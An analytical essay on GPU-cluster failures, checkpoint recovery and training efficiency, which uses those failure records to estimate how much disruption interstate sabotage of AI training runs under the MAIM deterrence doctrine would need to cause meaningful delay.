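A cluster of a million GPUs would normally train a larger model than Llama 3, with a larger checkpoint. Epoch AI accounts for this by scaling the number of parameters with the amount of computation, and finds a limit on cluster size between 94 billion and 9 sextillion GPUs, depending on how network capacity grows. But the calculation uses the cluster's computation per second instead of the total for the whole run, which the scaling rule requires. As written, it would give a model trained on 16,384 GPUs about 260 million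 parameters, while Llama 3, which was trained on that many, has 405 billion. Using the total for a 60-day run reduces the lower limit from 94 billion GPUs to about 41 million. This is still well above a million, so the error does not overturn the conclusion.

### Recovery time separates the two estimates

The missing recovery time is the larger problem. The article bases its 5-minute estimate for Llama 3 on how long storage would take to send every GPU its data. It treats saving as slower than recovery because saving sends data to four machines, while recovery needs to read from only one.

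The table shows effective training time on 100,000 GPUs after adding recovery to the formula, with the same 2.43-second save in every case.

| Time between failures | No recovery time | 5-minute recovery | 10-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, as Epoch AI assumes | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 18 minutes, as Salpekar and colleagues assume | 93% | 66% | 38% |

Changing the failure rate alone moves the result by 2 points, while changing the recovery time from zero to 10 minutes moves it by 34 points at one failure rate and 55 at the other. The bottom-right value is below Meta's 44% because it also excludes time spent on saving and rework. Simple subtraction overstates the loss when recovery takes up so much of the time, but recovery time still matters more than the failure rate.

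Meta's restart took 10 minutes, mostly to reconnect the GPUs and run the slow first step. Copying checkpoints through memory would not remove that time. Epoch AI is probably right that moving the data will not be the obstacle, but the other steps would still delay a restart.

At a million GPUs, with a failure every 3 minutes and a 5-minute recovery, a fully synchronous job would usually fail again before it had finished restarting. It would be training only about 19% of the time, before subtracting time spent redoing lost work. To keep total lost time at 10% with in-memory checkpoints, each failure could stop the job for only about 7 seconds, but the replicas in Meta's newer method wait 60 seconds before they treat a GPU that has stopped responding as failed.

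Training on a million GPUs is still possible in principle if most of them keep working when one fails. In a Google DeepMind simulation with 2.4 million chips, 86% of the time was productive, even with a higher failure rate than Epoch AI assumes. This required giving up synchronous training across the whole cluster.

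## Using ordinary failures as a baseline for sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries could hold back one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They meant projects to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it alone might be able to dominate the others, so its rivals would have a strong motive to disrupt the work before it succeeded. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

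Such a threat matters only if sabotage would cause a long enough delay. The failure records help estimate how much disruption would cause a given delay, at least for a single training run.

### How much delay deterrence needs

A country can deter a rival's project by making it likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening the rival with harm outside the project (deterrence by punishment). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate. But denial may be too weak a threat unless it makes failure nearly certain, and the essay concludes that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project. Its author took part in tabletop exercises in which the US and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither, though the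 author admits that the sample is small.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts attacks as effective if they delay US AI development by at least six months. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to disempower it, and about a 60% chance that China would then carry out effective attacks. Together these imply a 42% chance that attacks cause a delay of at least six months. He also gives a 60% chance that the US would then back down, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 25%.

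Shorter delays might also matter. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a determined rival. They expect the decisive phase, in which AI systems do AI research without human help, to take months to years, while one critic thinks it could take days to weeks. A week's delay could decide a race that lasts ten days, though it would matter little to a two-year project.

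Other critics doubt that a country could carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that developers could rebuild what they lost or move training elsewhere. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the US nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a more general regime of mutual sabotage threats, which would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough means to disrupt it.

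Most of this debate doesn't draw on measurements. A July 2026 essay on whether the US and China can deny each other AI gives numerical estimates, but it doesn't use ordinary failure rates. Its model starts from the share of a country's AI computing capacity that an attack destroys, and varies whether new chips keep arriving, whether the destruction continues, and whether the government gives the surviving capacity to the country's leading company.

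The essay's overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years, even after extensive attacks. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused delays of at most three years in every scenario. In the middle scenario, giving the leading company nine-tenths of the surviving capacity nearly eliminated the delay. These delays apply to a whole country's progress, whereas a failure record describes one job on one cluster. A six-month delay to a run could set a country back by much less than six months if another team were training a similar model.

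### Many short stops

Suppose that sabotage caused extra interruptions of the ordinary kind, and that each cost as much time as an average interruption of the Llama 3 run. That was at most 17 minutes, including rework. The number of extra stops needed for a delay is then the delay divided by the cost of each stop. For one week,

7 × 24 × 60 / 17 ≈ 593

or about 600 extra interruptions. Meta recorded 466 of all kinds in its 54-day snapshot. The full run lasted at least 78 days, and at the same rate it would have had about 680. A week's delay would therefore take more extra stops than the snapshot contained, and almost as many as the entire run probably had.

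If the extra stops all fell within the 54 days, in addition to the ordinary ones, the job would stop about once every 73 minutes instead of every 2.8 hours, and effective training time would fall from about 90% to 80%. Staff who sort interruptions by cause, as Meta did, would almost certainly notice the change.

The division is slightly too simple, because the extra week would have ordinary stops of its own. But some of the extra stops would happen while the job was already restarting, and each of those would delay the run by less than 17 minutes. If the stops are independent, the two corrections roughly cancel.

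Because 17 minutes is an upper limit, 600 is a lower limit. Delaney's threshold of six months equals about 15,500 stops of 17 minutes, 33 times the number in Meta's snapshot. For scale, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily paused part of its models' training for two weeks, about as long as 1,200 such stops.

This result depends on the software handling each extra stop like an ordinary one. If staff had to restart the job by hand and each stop lasted 3.3 hours, the median downtime for manual restarts of Solar Open, 51 stops would delay the run by a week. The delay therefore depends more on whether automatic recovery keeps working than on the number of stops.

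### Fewer machines

A run can also slow down because it has lost part of its capacity. Suppose that D days of training remain at full speed when the job permanently loses a share f of its machines. If speed is proportional to the number of machines, the remaining work takes D/(1 − f) days instead of D. The delay is the difference:

D/(1 − f) − D = D × f/(1 − f)

Losing 20% of the machines with 60 days left adds 15 days (60 × 0.2/0.8). The delay grows faster than the share lost, because the surviving machines have to do all the remaining work.

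If the machines come back after t days, before the run ends, the delay is only f × t days, because the job lost a fraction f of its normal progress on each of those days.

| Share of machines lost | Delay if the loss is permanent (60 days left) | Delay if the machines return after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 days | 0.5 days |
| 10% | 6.7 days | 1 day |
| 20% | 15 days | 2 days |
| 50% | 60 days | 5 days |
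| 90% | 540 days | 9 days |

The time needed to replace machines can therefore matter more than how many are missing. Losing half the cluster for 10 days delays a long training run less than losing a tenth of it permanently.

Spare servers reduce the delay only if there are enough of them. With a reserve of 0.4%, the share Epoch AI considers sufficient for ordinary failures, a permanent 20% loss would still add 14.7 days. In Google's planning figures for Ironwood, the largest job uses 130 of a pod's 144 cubes, leaving about 10% of the pod outside the job. A 20% loss would leave about 115 cubes and, if all of them were healthy, add about 8 days.

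A developer can also take machines from its other work. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs in a cluster of about 24,000. If the cluster had lost 20% of its GPUs, about 19,200 would have remained, enough for the whole run. Meta's other projects would have been delayed instead. The July 2026 model similarly assumes that the leading company gets most of a country's surviving capacity.

The formula can also underestimate the delay, because a job cannot always use every machine that survives. Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs used 12 replicas of 8,192. After a 20% loss, the remaining GPUs would be enough for only nine complete replicas. Training would continue at 75% of full speed instead of 80%, and 60 days of work would take 20 extra days instead of 15. The developer could avoid part of this delay by resizing the replicas, but that takes engineering work.

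Over longer periods, the permanent-loss column is far too pessimistic because new machines keep arriving. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, while deliveries of new chips continue as planned. The country would have 1.1 times its original capacity after one year instead of 2 times, and 3.1 times after two years instead of 4. Using its own growth forecast, the July 2026 essay also finds that destroying even 90% of existing capacity has surprisingly little lasting effect if the buildout continues. Its author concedes that an attack would probably discourage private investors, in which case the government would have to pay for the replacements.

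### A complete stop

When the whole job stops, the delay is the length of the outage, plus the time to restart, plus the time to repeat lost training. For a long outage, most of the delay is the outage itself. If a run stops for two days and has to repeat half an hour of training, the repeated training adds about 1% to the delay.

Rework becomes the larger part of the delay if the recent checkpoints are missing or unusable. Suppose the same two-day outage happens on day 60 of a run. If the newest usable checkpoint is a week old, the total delay is nine days. If no checkpoint survives, the team has to start again, and the delay is 62 days. Losing every checkpoint causes a longer delay the later it happens. If it happened at a random moment in a 90-day run, the average loss would be 45 days of training.

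MIRI's argument that sabotage only delays a project depends on good checkpoints. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the run ended and could then restart or return to the last good checkpoint. MIRI grants that they might not notice at once and would then have more work to repeat.

Silent data corruption is the ordinary failure most similar to sabotage. Failure records omit the cases that nobody noticed, so they cannot show how long the worst cases lasted.

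A developer can limit the loss at little cost by keeping older checkpoints and storing some of them at another site. Copying a Llama 3 405B checkpoint of about 5 terabytes would take about 67 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an illustrative speed that is modest for a large data centre. With daily copies, the team would have to repeat at most a little over a day of training, as long as the latest copy was sound. A run would lose all its progress only if every copy failed at once or the team had never made one.

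### Why the record fits the short stops best

The published records provide plenty of evidence about short stops, with hundreds of examples, but little about losing a large share or all of a cluster, because hardware faults are mostly small and independent. ByteDance traced the fault to a single server in 99% of cases, and only three of Meta's 466 interruptions needed significant manual work.

Independent failures are very unlikely to take out a large share of a cluster at once, as a rough calculation shows. Meta's cluster had 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day across 2,048 servers. If each one took a server out of service for a day, about eight servers, or 0.4% of the total, would be out on an average day. If the failures were independent, the chance of 20 or more servers (about 1%) being out on any given day would be roughly one in 6,000, and the chance of losing 20% would be essentially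 zero.

ByteDance sizes its reserve of spare servers for that pattern, so its good results are no evidence that a run could absorb the loss of hundreds of servers at once.

The records are also too short to measure rare events. The Llama 3 snapshot, Meta's later job, ByteDance's two long runs and Solar Open cover about 300 days in total. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened during a period, the upper limit on its rate is about three per period, with 95% confidence. So even if none of these runs had a site-wide outage, the records would be compatible with one every 100 days, which would matter a great deal to a three-month run.

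Published records come from runs that finished. A developer that abandoned a run after a disaster would have less reason to publish. This selection probably makes recovery, especially from long stops, look more reliable than it is.

Meta's fixes for faulty GPUs sharply reduced those interruptions in its later job, but a human saboteur could change approach after a repair. The defender would adapt too, so it is hard to tell whether an average taken from hardware faults would be too high or too low for sabotage.

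Records of interruptions also don't capture delay caused by the threat of sabotage alone. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, leaving less for research even if no sabotage took place. This could delay a project by months without causing any extra interruptions.

### Accidents that stop a whole site

Ordinary accidents sometimes disable many machines at once, so the baseline includes large outages as well as single-server failures. In the OPT-175B run, the cloud provider reportedly deleted the entire cluster by mistake. Better-documented cases come from data centres used for work other than AI training.

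On 29 March 2025, one of Google Cloud's zones in Ohio lost utility power, and its backup batteries failed to bridge the gap until the generators started. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 10 minutes, according to Google's incident report. A training run confined to that zone would have lost at least that much time, about the same as 22 Llama 3 interruptions at the 17-minute limit. The outage would still amount to less than 0.3% of a 90-day run.

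A battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 had much longer effects. It took more than 600 public systems offline. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out, and the government needed weeks to restore all the services. The government also permanently lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because that storage system had no outside backup.

An illustrative three-week repair would delay a training run about as long as 1,800 stops of 17 minutes each. The lost files correspond to losing every checkpoint. However, 858 terabytes is about 170 times the estimated size of a Llama 3 checkpoint, so a developer could copy its own most important data elsewhere far more easily.

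The run might not have to wait for the repair. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move training to another facility, in which case the delay would be the time needed to free and prepare a second cluster. For a run on a few hundred GPUs, a cloud provider may have a cluster available within days. Few sites in the world would be large enough for a run on 100,000 GPUs, and those would already be in use. Larger runs may therefore take longer to recover from the loss of a site, although they may recover faster from small faults.

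These two accidents show that outages can last from hours to weeks, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate. Neither site is known to have been training a large AI model at the time, so the accidents also don't show how quickly a training run would have resumed.

### Practised recovery and thin margins

Large developers are so used to recovering from failures that short disruptions may barely delay them. But in synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs, ordinary failures would leave little slack.

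The table compares what it would take to add a week to 54 days of training. The last column shows the ratio of extra stops to ordinary stops, which include planned stops where the record lists them.

| Run | Time lost per stop | Ordinary stops in 54 days | Extra stops for a week's delay | Extra stops per ordinary stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about 2 hours | 8–15 | 84 | 5–11 |
| ByteDance, dense model | about 22 minutes | 105 | 458 | 4.4 |
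| Llama 3 405B | at most 17 minutes | 466 | at least 593 | at least 1.3 |
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | about 5–8 minutes | about 510 | 1,260–2,016 | 2.5–4 |
| 100,000 GPUs, synchronous | 10 minutes | 4,320 | about 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 GPUs, replicas | about 3.6 minutes | 4,320 | about 2,800 | 0.65 |

The bottom two rows are projections that use Meta's assumption of a failure every 18 minutes and leave out rework.

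It takes more short stops to delay the largest cluster by a given time than it took to delay the Llama 3 cluster at its 17-minute limit. Each extra stop delays the run by about 10 minutes, so a week's delay takes about 1,000 stops. These figures hold even though the job is training only part of the time, because an extra stop during a restart only prolongs that restart, which offsets the slower progress afterwards.

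A 23% rise in the number of stops would delay the largest cluster by a week over 54 days, whereas the number of stops in the Llama 3 run would have had to more than double to cause the same delay. A new batch of unreliable servers could cause a 23% rise without anyone intending it. Kokolis and colleagues saw the failure rate on one of Meta's research clusters vary sevenfold within a year.

The thin margin comes from slow recovery as much as from the size of the cluster. Causing the same week of delay would require a 65% rise in failures with replicas, and about the same rise with synchronous training if servers failed only as often as they did in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The table therefore does not support a general claim that larger runs are easier to sabotage.

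Idle GPUs are expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten recovery, which also makes short disruptions less effective as a threat. Strategists disagree about whether that is desirable. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the United States can avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes. Ordinary fault tolerance already provides some of this resilience, but only against disruptions that end in minutes and leave the data centre intact.
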